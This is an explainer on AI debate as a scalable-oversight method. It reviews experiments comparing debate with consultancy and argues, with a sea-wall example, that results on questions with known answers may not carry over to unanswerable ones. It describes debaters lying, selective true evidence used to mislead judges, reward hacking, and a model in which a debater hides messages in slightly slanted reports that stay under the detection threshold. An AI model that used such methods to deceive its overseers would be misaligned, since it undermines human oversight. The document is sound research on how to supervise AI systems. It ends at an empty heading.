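# AI debate on questions without checkable evidence or ground truth

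## How AI debate works and what it needs to be able to check

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. The verdicts can then serve as the reward that trains the debaters. Researchers class debate as a form of scalable oversight, which studies how a weaker supervisor can supervise a stronger system. They intend it for questions nobody has the answer to. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that anyone who had the correct answers would train on them directly and skip the judge. Their examples of suitable tasks include summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values.

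*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced debate to address a limit on what human feedback can teach AI systems. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They cannot demonstrate a robot's backflip, but they can recognize a good one. On harder tasks, they cannot tell good work from bad even when they see it. A second AI system could help by pointing out flaws, but its criticisms may also be hard to judge, as may criticisms of those criticisms. The paper proposed having two systems continue this exchange until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

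### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

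The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to pick the debater who made the most useful true statement. After training, the system can give its opening answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where a user should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further objection, Bali wins. She may not switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Bali beats Alaska.

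The two follow a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, and the hope is that this line is evidence about the rest. If Alice is a strong debater and her best objection to Bali failed, her other objections would probably have failed too. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice who cannot evaluate a single move can still learn something about an opening by watching two strong players finish the game. The novice can do this because the game ends with a score that anyone can count.

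Debate depends on what the 2018 paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater who lies gives its opponent a way to win, and training should push both debaters towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The style of an argument can interfere with this advantage for honesty. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI-written debates about detective stories. Manipulative styles of argument moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them, whether or not that side was accusing the real culprit.

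### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Researchers test whether a second debater helps by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge may question the expert. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy. The experimenters assign the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chat models on people's ratings. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge in consultancy.

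The even split makes the comparison with debate fair, but it also makes the consultant a worse adviser than most real models would be. When a study reports that debate beat consultancy, it usually means that debate beat a consultant that argued for the wrong answer half the time. For this reason, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tests open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to argue for.

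Human judges do tend to be more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Michael and colleagues, who hid the relevant story from the judge, measured 84% accuracy after debate and 74% after consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, hid nothing and used claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. Their human judges went from 41.3% correct before a debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Even after debate, judges choosing between two answers were wrong more than two times in five.

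### What the judge has to be able to see

Some questions involve more material than a person could examine, and Irving and colleagues give the examples of a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky and the whole internet. They propose letting the debaters reveal small pieces of the material as they argue, provided that a revealed piece cannot be faked. They remark that debate is useless without this condition. For example, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads or tails if the coin stays hidden.

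Suppose both debaters saw the coin and the judge did not. The honest debater says heads and the liar says tails. The liar can repeat anything the honest debater adds (the light was good, I looked twice), changing only "heads" to "tails". The judge will be right half the time, however skilled the debaters are. Refuting the lie is no easier than telling it, so the central claim is false for this question. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay that calls for debate experiments with human debaters, turns this remark into a requirement that there be some facts the judge can look up, or can recognise as true once a debater presents them. Below, "inspectable evidence" means material that the judge can look at during the debate and that the debaters cannot fake.

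In the 2018 paper's experiment, each piece of evidence was a single pixel from an image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Both debaters saw the whole digit, but the judge, a small image-recognition network, did not. One debater committed to the true label and the other to a false one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six, or four in a harder version. They could choose which pixels to show but could not alter them. The judge picked whichever of the two labels it scored higher.

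Irving and colleagues had trained the judge in advance on randomly chosen pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4% with six random pixels and 48.2% with four. When the debaters chose the pixels, accuracy rose to 88.9% with six and 85.2% with four, even though a liar trying to mislead the judge had picked half of them. The rules also favoured the liar, who won an image if any of the nine false labels succeeded. When the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won on any mistake by the judge, the honest side's win rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

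The successful lies tended to be claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9. The liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the written digit, so an honest debater could not point to the blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. Irving and colleagues think this is probably why the lies worked. We can learn little about persuasion from this experiment, since the debaters were search programs that used no language and had full access to the judge's network.

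Irving and colleagues also built a version for human players, which uses a photograph of a cat or a dog and lets each debater reveal one pixel during the whole debate. The pixel works mostly as a threat. If Alice describes a spot as the green of a cat's eye and Bob knows it is brown, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted that she is right. The judge may therefore never need to check a pixel, as long as checking is possible. In informal play the honest side usually won, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* warns against reading much into this, because human liars give themselves away in ways that AI systems might not. For example, a judge could expose a human liar by asking both players to name as many details as possible in fifteen seconds.

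### Three substitutes for the pixel

Debates in words need something that serves the same purpose as the pixel. The most direct substitute is the verified quote. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a program compares each quotation with the source text and marks it as verified only if it matches exactly, and the judge is instructed to trust only verified quotes. This method assumes that a text exists, that it contains what the judge needs, and that it is authoritative on the question. A short story, for example, is completely authoritative on its own plot. The program checks only the wording, so the judge still has to decide what the passage means.

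A citation points to a source outside the debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) gave AI debaters sources on disputed claims about COVID-19 and had them cite those sources. Human judges reached 70.1% accuracy after debate and 60.0% after consultancy. A citation protects the judge only if the source is reliable, the judge can consult it, and somebody has already investigated the question. In this study, experts had labelled the claims true or false against published journal articles before any debate began.

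Zooming in means narrowing a large dispute, step by step, to one small claim. In the final step, the judge rules on that claim, which may be very small but must be one the judge can check. For example, one debater summarises the evidence, the other challenges one part of the summary, and the debate continues on that part alone. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies a mathematical version in which one side writes out an entire computation, the other points to a single alleged error, and the judge checks only that spot. The theorems about how much a weak judge can decide this way assume that the judge gets that one check right. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) includes the assumption in its definitions, where a question breaks down into a tree of smaller ones and a single query to an oracle, a stand-in for human judgment, settles each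 question at the bottom.

### Four ways a check can be missing

Sometimes the outcome has not happened yet, and no one can check whether a forecast was right until resolution, when it turns out true or false. Unlike in the hidden coin case, the debaters do not know the answer either, so a debater who defends a forecast that later fails has not lied. Because the central claim is about lies, it covers at most the facts and calculations that debaters use to support their forecasts.

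An outcome can also arrive too late to be useful. The consequences of a decision may appear only after it is irreversible or everyone involved has died. In principle, someone could score the debate then, but the score cannot guide the decision or help train the judge who made it.

In disputes about values, two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do, and no later event will show which of them was right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* predicts that some of these disagreements, between individuals and between cultures, would remain even if everyone had unlimited knowledge and time to reflect.

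Finally, an answer may already exist that no available person can recognise. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference, but the judge does not know what the words in it mean. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge might still follow the logic mechanically, and admit that this should leave readers uneasy. Other questions may require more specialisms than any one person has, or deeper expertise than any human has. In such cases, the judge can see all the evidence and still not understand it well enough to decide.

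For questions that are too hard, the original design by Irving and colleagues has the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds that an AI system in doubt can usually do nothing while people gather more data, advice that depends on waiting being safe.

### The sea wall

A made-up example includes all of these in one dispute. Alice argues that a coastal city should build a sea wall now, Bob argues that it should wait until 2040, and the city council is the judge. The council cannot stay neutral by doing nothing, because that would mean waiting, as Bob proposes.

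London faces a real decision of a similar kind. The Environment Agency, which operates the Thames Barrier, expects it to protect the city until 2070 and says the sea could rise by more than a metre by 2100 (*Have your say on future of Thames Estuary flood risk*). The agency has brought the deadline for choosing what comes next forward from 2050 to 2040 (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*), and it calls for the chosen option to be in place by 2070 (*Taking an adaptive approach*).

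The invented dispute has five parts:

| Part | What Alice and Bob dispute | What the council can inspect | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured fact | Today's sea level at the city | Tide-gauge records | Nothing |
| Forecast | The rise by 2035 | Past measurements and the reasoning behind each estimate | The outcome has not happened yet |
| Distant consequence | Flood damage in 2100 | Models and their assumptions | The outcome comes too late to be of use |
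| Value | The claims of present taxpayers against those of future residents | Costs, and who would bear them | No observation can settle it |
| Expert judgment | Whether the engineering study is sound | The study itself | No available person can recognise the answer |

The World Meteorological Organization's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026) reports that global sea level rose by 4.75 millimetres a year from 2012 to 2025, compared with 2.65 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2011. Alice and Bob can both cite these measurements accurately, but the measurements don't settle the forecast of how much the sea will rise at the council's own shore over the next ten years. Over that period, global sea level would rise by just under 5 centimetres at the recent rate, a little under 3 at the earlier rate, and more than either if the rise accelerates further.

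Bob's best argument is probably that if the council waits until 2040, it will know how far the sea had risen by 2035. But whether or not it waits, the council has to commit before it can see the damage in 2100. Even if Alice and Bob agreed on all these figures, they could still disagree on the value question of how much people alive today should pay to protect people not yet born.

Suppose an AI system produced the engineering study, and nobody the city can hire can follow its model of waves and foundations from beginning to end. The study is either sound or it is not, and the council has every page of it. But if the debate narrowed to one line of the model, the council would be ruling on a claim that none of its members can assess.

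## Why debate experiments use questions with known answers

Most debate experiments use questions whose answers the experimenters already know, so they can check whether the judge decided correctly. Their list of correct answers, which the judge does not see, is called the answer key. If the city council rules for Alice, there is no answer key to check its ruling against.

An answer key lets experimenters mark the judge's verdict after the debate, while inspectable evidence gives the honest debater something to show the judge during the debate. The hidden coin has an answer key but no inspectable evidence, because the experimenter uncovers it only after the verdict. In the sea-wall dispute, the council can inspect the tide-gauge records behind the forecast, but nobody can mark its verdict until 2035.

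Questions about a short story have a known answer, which the story settles, and evidence that a debater can quote. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used such questions. So did Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, except that their judges could open the story for 90 seconds. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems, where the judge sees the whole program from the start and a critic can name an input on which it fails. Moral dilemmas have neither a known answer nor checkable evidence. Closed-book science questions have a known answer but little evidence to inspect, because the judge can weigh a claim about chemistry only against what it already knows.

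| | The judge has something to inspect | The judge has little or nothing to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters hold a key | Questions about a story or article (Parrish and colleagues; Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues; part of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*); programming problems and grid puzzles (Elasky and colleagues) | Closed-book science and general knowledge (another part of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*; side experiments by Khan and colleagues) |
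| Nobody holds a key | The rise in sea level by 2035, argued from tide-gauge records | Moral dilemmas |

### Sandwiching

All the studies in the table are in the top row. If researchers tested debate on the unanswered questions it is meant for, they could not tell whether it had worked. Sandwiching avoids this problem by using a task that is too hard for the judge but not for experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed the method in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The name refers to the model's ability at the task, which is between that of non-experts and that of experts.

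Cotra's example is medical advice. People with no medical training try to get sound advice from a language model trained on far more medical text than they have read. They can use any technique, including debate, but they can't ask a doctor or consult the medical literature, because they are practising for a time when there is no expert to ask. Once they are satisfied with the model's advice, doctors assess it. Cotra endorsed a reader's condition that the experts be "completely and totally absent from the training process".

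In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version without experts, using multiple-choice questions that already had an answer key. Some came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. Others came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about stories of around 5,000 words, which participants had five minutes to answer. Participants could chat with an AI assistant, but there was no debate. With the assistant, their accuracy rose from 57% to 75% on the exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the story questions. The model alone reached at most 66% and 67%, respectively. These results came from four people per task, after the researchers removed one unusually strong participant from each group.

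Using an answer key instead of experts made the experiment much easier to run but limited what it could show. Bowman and colleagues could use only unambiguous multiple-choice questions, and they could not measure how well an expert would have done with the same model. They also told participants the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. They point out that this feedback has no counterpart when the supervisors are themselves uncertain of the answer. Participants reported that the assistant helped more with factual questions than with matters of interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent things.

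Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to non-experts who describe in plain language the software they want an AI system to build.

### What experimenters do with the key

Judge accuracy is the standard measure in debate experiments. For *N* questions it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{J_i = a_i^*\}$$

where $J_i$ is the answer the judge picks after the debate on question *i*, and $a_i^*$ is the answer in the key. The bracketed expression counts 1 when the two match and 0 when they don't. Without a key there is no $a_i^*$, and nothing to compute.

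If we replace $a_i^*$ with the answer that a debater defended, the same formula gives that debater's win rate. Calculating the win rate requires no answer key, and Khan and colleagues used it to rank debaters by persuasiveness. But it does not show whether the judge is choosing correct answers. When a model debates a copy of itself and each copy takes each side once, the win rate is 50% whether the judge is always right or always wrong.

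Experimenters also need the answer key before the debate begins. They use it to give one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and to make a consultant argue for the wrong answer exactly half the time. They also need the key to measure a judge's accuracy and check whether the judge's confidence is justified. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, participants' average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80% when they had the assistant's help, exceeding their 75% accuracy.

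The answer key matters even more for detecting reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to exploit errors in how it is scored. Khan and colleagues did not train their models, but they imitated some of the pressure of training by having each model write several drafts and submit the most persuasive one. This helped both consultants and debaters win over the judge more often, but the judge became less accurate with consultants and more accurate with debaters. Because the judge's approval rose in both cases, the researchers needed the key to tell these outcomes apart.

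The remaining reasons are practical. Parrish and colleagues, Michael and colleagues, and Khan and colleagues all used the QuALITY dataset, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* included it as one of nine tasks. Sharing a dataset makes it easier to see what a change of protocol does. Ready-made answer keys also save money. The last of these studies used 128 questions from each task and made about 5 million calls to language models. A program can mark verdicts on that scale at almost no cost, while a panel of experts would first have to reach its own answer to every question.

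### Experiments with a hidden or half-read text

The early human experiments found no benefit from debate. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 writers to read stories and argue for a right or a wrong answer, with up to three extracts in support. Then 194 online workers judged the questions, with 90 seconds to look at the story. They had the story alone, the story with the extracts, or the story with both the extracts and the arguments. The extracts improved the judges' accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further. In about half the questions, the wrong option had fooled hurried readers, and careful readers had considered it the best decoy. On these, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with extracts, and 71.7% with extracts and arguments.

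One possible explanation was that neither argument addressed the other. A follow-up paper, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes per judgment. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, judges chose the right answer 74.8% of the time when they saw only extracts, 72.8% when they also read the arguments, and 72.2% when they read the counter-arguments as well. The differences were not statistically significant.

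In 2023, Michael and colleagues changed several things at once. Their judges could not open the story, the debaters were people (12 of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team), and the judge could question them and decide when to stop. Judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, although those judging debates saw only 3.5% of the story on average. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage disappeared, with 78% accuracy after debate and 80% after consultancy. GPT-4 consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled judges 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants.

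Khan and colleagues got a benefit from AI debaters in 2024, by choosing the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. The judges again could not see the story:

| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared debate with different baselines. Parrish and colleagues tested whether arguments help judges who already have the story and the best extracts from it, while the later experiments tested whether debate helps judges who have neither. Judges who start with neither have much more room to improve, and part of their improvement probably comes simply from debaters showing them relevant passages. None of these experiments shows that debate works better than letting the judge read the text at leisure. In the study by Khan and colleagues,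 AI judges scored 92.5% with full access to the stories and 76% through debate.

### Experiments with nothing hidden

Khan and colleagues chose stories hidden from the judge after debate had failed in other settings. They had first used GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten standard sets of questions, with nothing hidden from the judge. Debate did worse than the best of several ways of prompting a single model on nine of them. The exception was TruthfulQA, a collection of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Debates between copies of GPT-4 also failed to help a weaker judge, Claude 2. On graduate-level science questions, the debaters often seemed to lack the knowledge to build a persuasive case.

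*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a Google DeepMind study from 2024, compared the two settings systematically. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models of varying strength, including Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, acted as judge. Debate beat consultancy in both settings. The harder test was whether it also beat a judge answering alone. It did when the debaters had an article the judge could not see, except with the weakest judge. With nothing hidden, the results for text questions depended on the judge:

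| Judge, with nothing hidden | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

The same study's open consultancy looks more like real use, because the AI system chooses which answer to argue for. Judges believed the consultant about as often when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. In open debate, where one debater chooses an answer and the other must argue against it, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. This is some of the better evidence for debate, because a supervisor without an answer key mainly has to worry about an AI system that argues convincingly for a wrong answer, whether sincerely or deliberately.

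Elasky and colleagues investigated why debate succeeds in some cases and fails in others. One AI model, the proposer, writes a solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle. Another copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees and argues its case. A weaker model, the judge, sees the problem, the solution and the exchange, and decides whether the solution is correct. They compare this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic.

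Accuracy would be misleading here. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 74% accurate even though it catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues instead use macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". Each F1 score is high only if the judge gives that verdict to most of the solutions that deserve it and to few others. The judge that approves everything gets 0.85 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is about 0.43.

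Debate raised the judge's macro-F1 in three of five pairings of debater and judge. The gains were 14.0 and 15.7 percentage points on the puzzles and 14.0 on the programming problems, although the last fell to 7.3 when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The other two pairings, both on programming, showed no effect. Two conditions held in the successful pairings and failed in the others:

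- The critic was better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that saw only the problem and the solution. In the unsuccessful pairings there was practically no gap.
- The judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. The successful judges worked through the problem themselves in 91% to 100% of the correct verdicts they reached after full debates. One of the unsuccessful judges did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. With a critic present, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

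The judge therefore needs a critic that knows more than it does, and must not simply accept what the critic says. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings are few, and that the successful pairings also used the more capable models. Because both conditions failed together, the experiment doesn't show what happens when only one fails. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the idea that debate works by following an argument down to its weakest point, at least for models not trained to debate.

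### Whether test questions should have verifiable answers

Researchers disagree about whether to keep testing debate only on questions with known answers. Rahman and colleagues, who used COVID-19 claims that experts had already labelled, argue that test sets should be verifiable. Carro and colleagues, in a 2025 paper, argue that debate needs testing on subjective questions too.

Questions with known answers let experimenters distinguish good persuasion from bad. If a judge changes sides after reading a debate on a moral dilemma, it may have noticed a consideration it had missed, or a fluent debater may have misled it. Without an answer key, the experimenter can't tell which. Elasky and colleagues chose code and puzzles for this reason, although their long-term interest is in tasks such as planning research, where correctness is hard to check. Khan and colleagues likewise recommend filtering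 out questions that readers consider unanswerable.

The argument for using subjective questions is that verifiable ones leave out some of what makes disputes hard. A reader of Cotra's post objected that people mostly agree on how to judge medical advice, so we would learn little from success there about building AI that does good things in general, where people disagree about the standards themselves. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that debate may work differently on political, ethical and ideologically charged questions.

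The two positions are compatible if we use the subjective tests only to find certain failures. Khan and colleagues found that AI judges sometimes reversed their verdict when the two answers swapped places, occasionally while remaining more than 98% confident. We can detect that inconsistency without an answer key. A protocol that fails such a test on moral questions is unreliable on them, even if it is accurate on questions about short stories. If it passes, we still don't know whether its verdicts are right.

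### What has to hold for the results to carry over

The judge never sees the key during a debate, so the existence of a key cannot itself affect the verdict. The trouble is that whatever gives a question a key often makes it easier to debate as well. A story that settles the answer also supplies the quotations, and a program that a computer can test is one in which a critic can point to a failure. For accuracy on keyed questions to tell us about accuracy on unkeyed ones, the two kinds of question must be alike in every respect that affects the judge's chance of being right. The experiments point to at least seven:

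1. One of the answers has to be right, or at least better. The experiments guarantee this by selection and so cannot test it. Khan and colleagues kept only questions on which every reader with unlimited time had chosen the keyed answer and called the question unambiguous. Even in this kind of material, Michael and colleagues found some faulty questions, and debates on them turned into arguments about what the question writer had had in mind. A dispute about values has no question writer to second-guess.

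2. The honest debater needs something to show that a liar cannot match. The 2024 experiments bear on this, since debate did more for judges when there was an article to quote. But hiding an article also leaves the judge ignorant, and an ignorant judge has more to gain from any help. The comparison cannot separate the two effects.

3. The critic has to be better than the judge at recognising right answers. Elasky and colleagues tested this for code and puzzles, and they advise anyone planning to use debate to measure the gap on their own questions first. Measuring it takes a key, so nobody can follow that advice for questions that lack one.

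4. The judge has to check claims and not just weigh testimony. The same experiment tested this too. Here the outlook is better, because a supervisor can read a judge's reasoning and see whether it checked anything without knowing the right answer. There still has to be something it could check.

5. The judge has to start with an open mind, or debate has to work on judges who don't. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge's prior belief in each answer was between 45% and 55%, because nobody has opinions about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. People do have opinions about taxes and sea walls. These judges also learned the correct answer after every debate, which let them improve with practice in a way that a judge of unkeyed questions could not.

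6. The benefit has to survive as questions get harder. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) offers some encouragement. It divides its questions into easy and hard ones, and debate beat ordinary consultancy by 9 percentage points on both (82.5% against 73.5%, and 65.7% against 56.7%). Its hard questions still had answers that somebody knew.

7. Debaters must not give themselves away when they argue for the wrong side. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when told to defend a wrong answer on standard exam questions, probably because developers had trained them to be honest. A judge can score 100% against an opponent that always gives up. They reduced the problem by using stories in which a wrong answer was easy to defend, but it would not help to rely on such concessions for a forecast, where the debater on the losing side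 does not know that it is wrong.

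## What quotations and citations can still establish

A verified quote gives the honest debater evidence that a liar cannot invent, because a program has matched it word for word against the source. The program that Khan and colleagues used checks only passages that a debater has tagged as quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* uses the same system and instructs the judge to treat words in ordinary quotation marks as unverified.

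The quoted words may still be false, unrepresentative of the source, or too little to support the debater's conclusion. Suppose an engineering report says that a wall would hold in most storms but fail in the worst ones. A debater who quotes only "would hold in most storms" still gets a verified mark. Michael and colleagues excluded questions that a single quotation could easily settle, so their judges usually had to infer something that no one passage stated.

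Citations are harder to check. A program can confirm that a document exists, but someone has to read it to see whether it supports the claim. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that since late 2022, courts have sanctioned people for filings that cite authorities that do not exist or do not support the point. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025, later updated) cites a tracker that had counted 1,345 incidents of fabricated citations by April 2026. Looking up each cited case would catch the ones that do not exist.

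Misleading use of real material is harder to catch. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), people checked claims in data-driven articles with the help of an automatic checker. The checker got 44 of 45 verdicts right on sound claims, but only 12 of 29 on misleading ones. The people did little better, with 42 of 45 and 15 of 29. Most of the errors on misleading claims were to accept them as verified.

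### Six accurate citations about the sea

Suppose the city council asks whether the sea at its own shore will rise by more than 4 centimetres from 2025 to 2035, an average of 4 millimetres a year. Alice says it will and Bob says it won't. Each has three accurate citations. The global figures come from the World Meteorological Organization, and the rest of the example is made up.

| Alice: more than 4 cm | Bob: 4 cm or less |
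|---|---|
| Global sea level rose 4.75 mm a year from 2012 to 2025 | Global sea level rose 2.65 mm a year from 1993 to 2011 |
| The city's tide gauge shows 5 mm a year over the past ten years | The same gauge shows 3 mm a year over the past fifty years |
| The ground under the harbour is sinking by 1 mm a year | A gauge at a port 40 km away shows 2.5 mm a year over the past ten years |

Getting from these figures to a forecast takes five steps:

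1. **Establishing the past rates (covered).** The council can look up all six figures, and neither side can deny the other's.
2. **Choosing the comparison cases (not covered).** The council has to decide whether the city's future will look more like its last ten years, its last fifty, or the record of a nearby port. Alice could cite a textbook that recommends recent records, but the council would still have to decide whether the advice fits this harbour.
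3. **Combining the figures (partly covered).** Alice adds the 1 mm of sinking to the gauge's 5 mm and gets 6. But a tide gauge measures the sea relative to the ground it stands on, so if it stands in the harbour, its 5 mm already includes the sinking. Both figures are right and the sum is wrong. Bob can show this by citing a description of how tide gauges work.
4. **Extrapolating (not covered).** No document records what the sea did between now and 2035. A published projection would only show that somebody else has made the same leap.
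5. **Weighing (not covered).** If the council gives the gauge's ten-year and fifty-year figures equal weight, it gets exactly 4 mm a year. Leaning even slightly towards either record decides the verdict.

The citations have still helped. Bob could have exposed Alice if she had invented a rate, and the two no longer disagree about how the sea level has changed so far. Much of their remaining disagreement is about whether the last ten years are a better guide than the last fifty. That is a much narrower question than whether the sea will rise a lot, and the council can ask an oceanographer about it or record that its decision depended on it.

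### Choosing among true statements

A debater can mislead the judge without misquoting anything. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave language models sets of true statements arranged to suggest a rumour that none of the statements established. Twelve of the fourteen models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time. In one case, a count of 13 people appeared alongside reports of a hostage-taking, and the model concluded there were 13 hostages. When an AI judge reviewed the statements together with five models' reports on them, it still accepted 57.7% to 69.5% of the rumours. Nobody argued the other side, so the results apply more to consultancy than to debate.

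The models became 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points more accurate when a monitoring program reported whether any single statement directly supported the claim. The program would be little help with a forecast, because no statement about past sea levels establishes the level in 2035, so it would flag both Alice and Bob.

Selective evidence can also mislead a judge who reaches the correct verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) gives the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. But that debater has chosen evidence that suggests maintenance was neglected, so the judge may also believe that neglect caused the damage, even though nobody debated the cause.

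Holland and colleagues study this with a mathematical model and no experiment. In the model, the question is a long computation of *T* steps, each producing a 1 or a 0 with some probability. Debater A reports that probability at every step. Debater B can challenge a report, and the judge then takes samples to test only that report and rules on it. If B never challenges a report, the last step gives the verdict.

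A also wants to convey the answer to a hidden yes-or-no question. It estimates each probability honestly and then shifts its report slightly, always in the same direction:

$$\text{report} = \text{honest estimate} + \Delta Q$$

Here *Q* is +1 if the hidden answer is yes and −1 if it is no, and Δ is the size of the slant. When Δ is small enough, an honest B almost never has grounds to object, and A's chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that the computation comes out in A's favour. But the information about the hidden question grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, until it levels off. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 51% of the time, 100 tosses will not reveal the bias, but 10,000 should give about 5,100 heads, two standard deviations above the 5,000 expected from a fair coin.

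The result depends on several conditions:

- The slant has to be small compared with the errors that the protocol tolerates.
- B has to be an honest cross-examiner, who objects only to reports that look inaccurate.
- The steps have to be uncertain, with probabilities between 1% and 99%. A step with only one possible result leaves no room for a slant.
- The judge has to be unsure about the hidden question beforehand.
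- The debate has to be long enough for the slants to add up.

The last condition is strict, because with the paper's constants the slant has to be smaller than 1 in 2,400. If most steps are close to fifty-fifty, A would need roughly a million of them to reveal one yes-or-no answer. The theorem is therefore of little use for a debate with six citations. It also measures only how much information the record carries. That information could be true, and the theorem doesn't show whether a judge would notice it or be misled by it.

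A simpler example in the same paper applies better to short debates. Suppose a list contains four correct answers, three in one half and one in the other. A searcher that looks at random and reports the first correct answer it finds will take it from the fuller half three times in four, so the report is a clue to which half is fuller. If the searcher can choose where to look, it can use its choice of answer to send a message while still giving only correct answers. A debater with ten documents that all prove the bridge unsafe can do the same by picking the three that mention skipped inspections.

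Holland and colleagues propose letting B challenge the average slant over a run of reports as well as the slant of any single report. The smallest slant that can be detected over 100 reports is about a tenth of the smallest that can be detected in one. In their model, a debater whose slant is large enough for this check to detect wins at most 1 time in 150, while an honest debater with a true claim still wins at least 3 times in 5. The judge has to do more checking and needs a neutral standard to measure the slant against. In the model, the judge can get that standard by sampling the true probabilities, but nobody can sample the neutral selection of documents about a bridge.

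### When the opponent can supply what is missing

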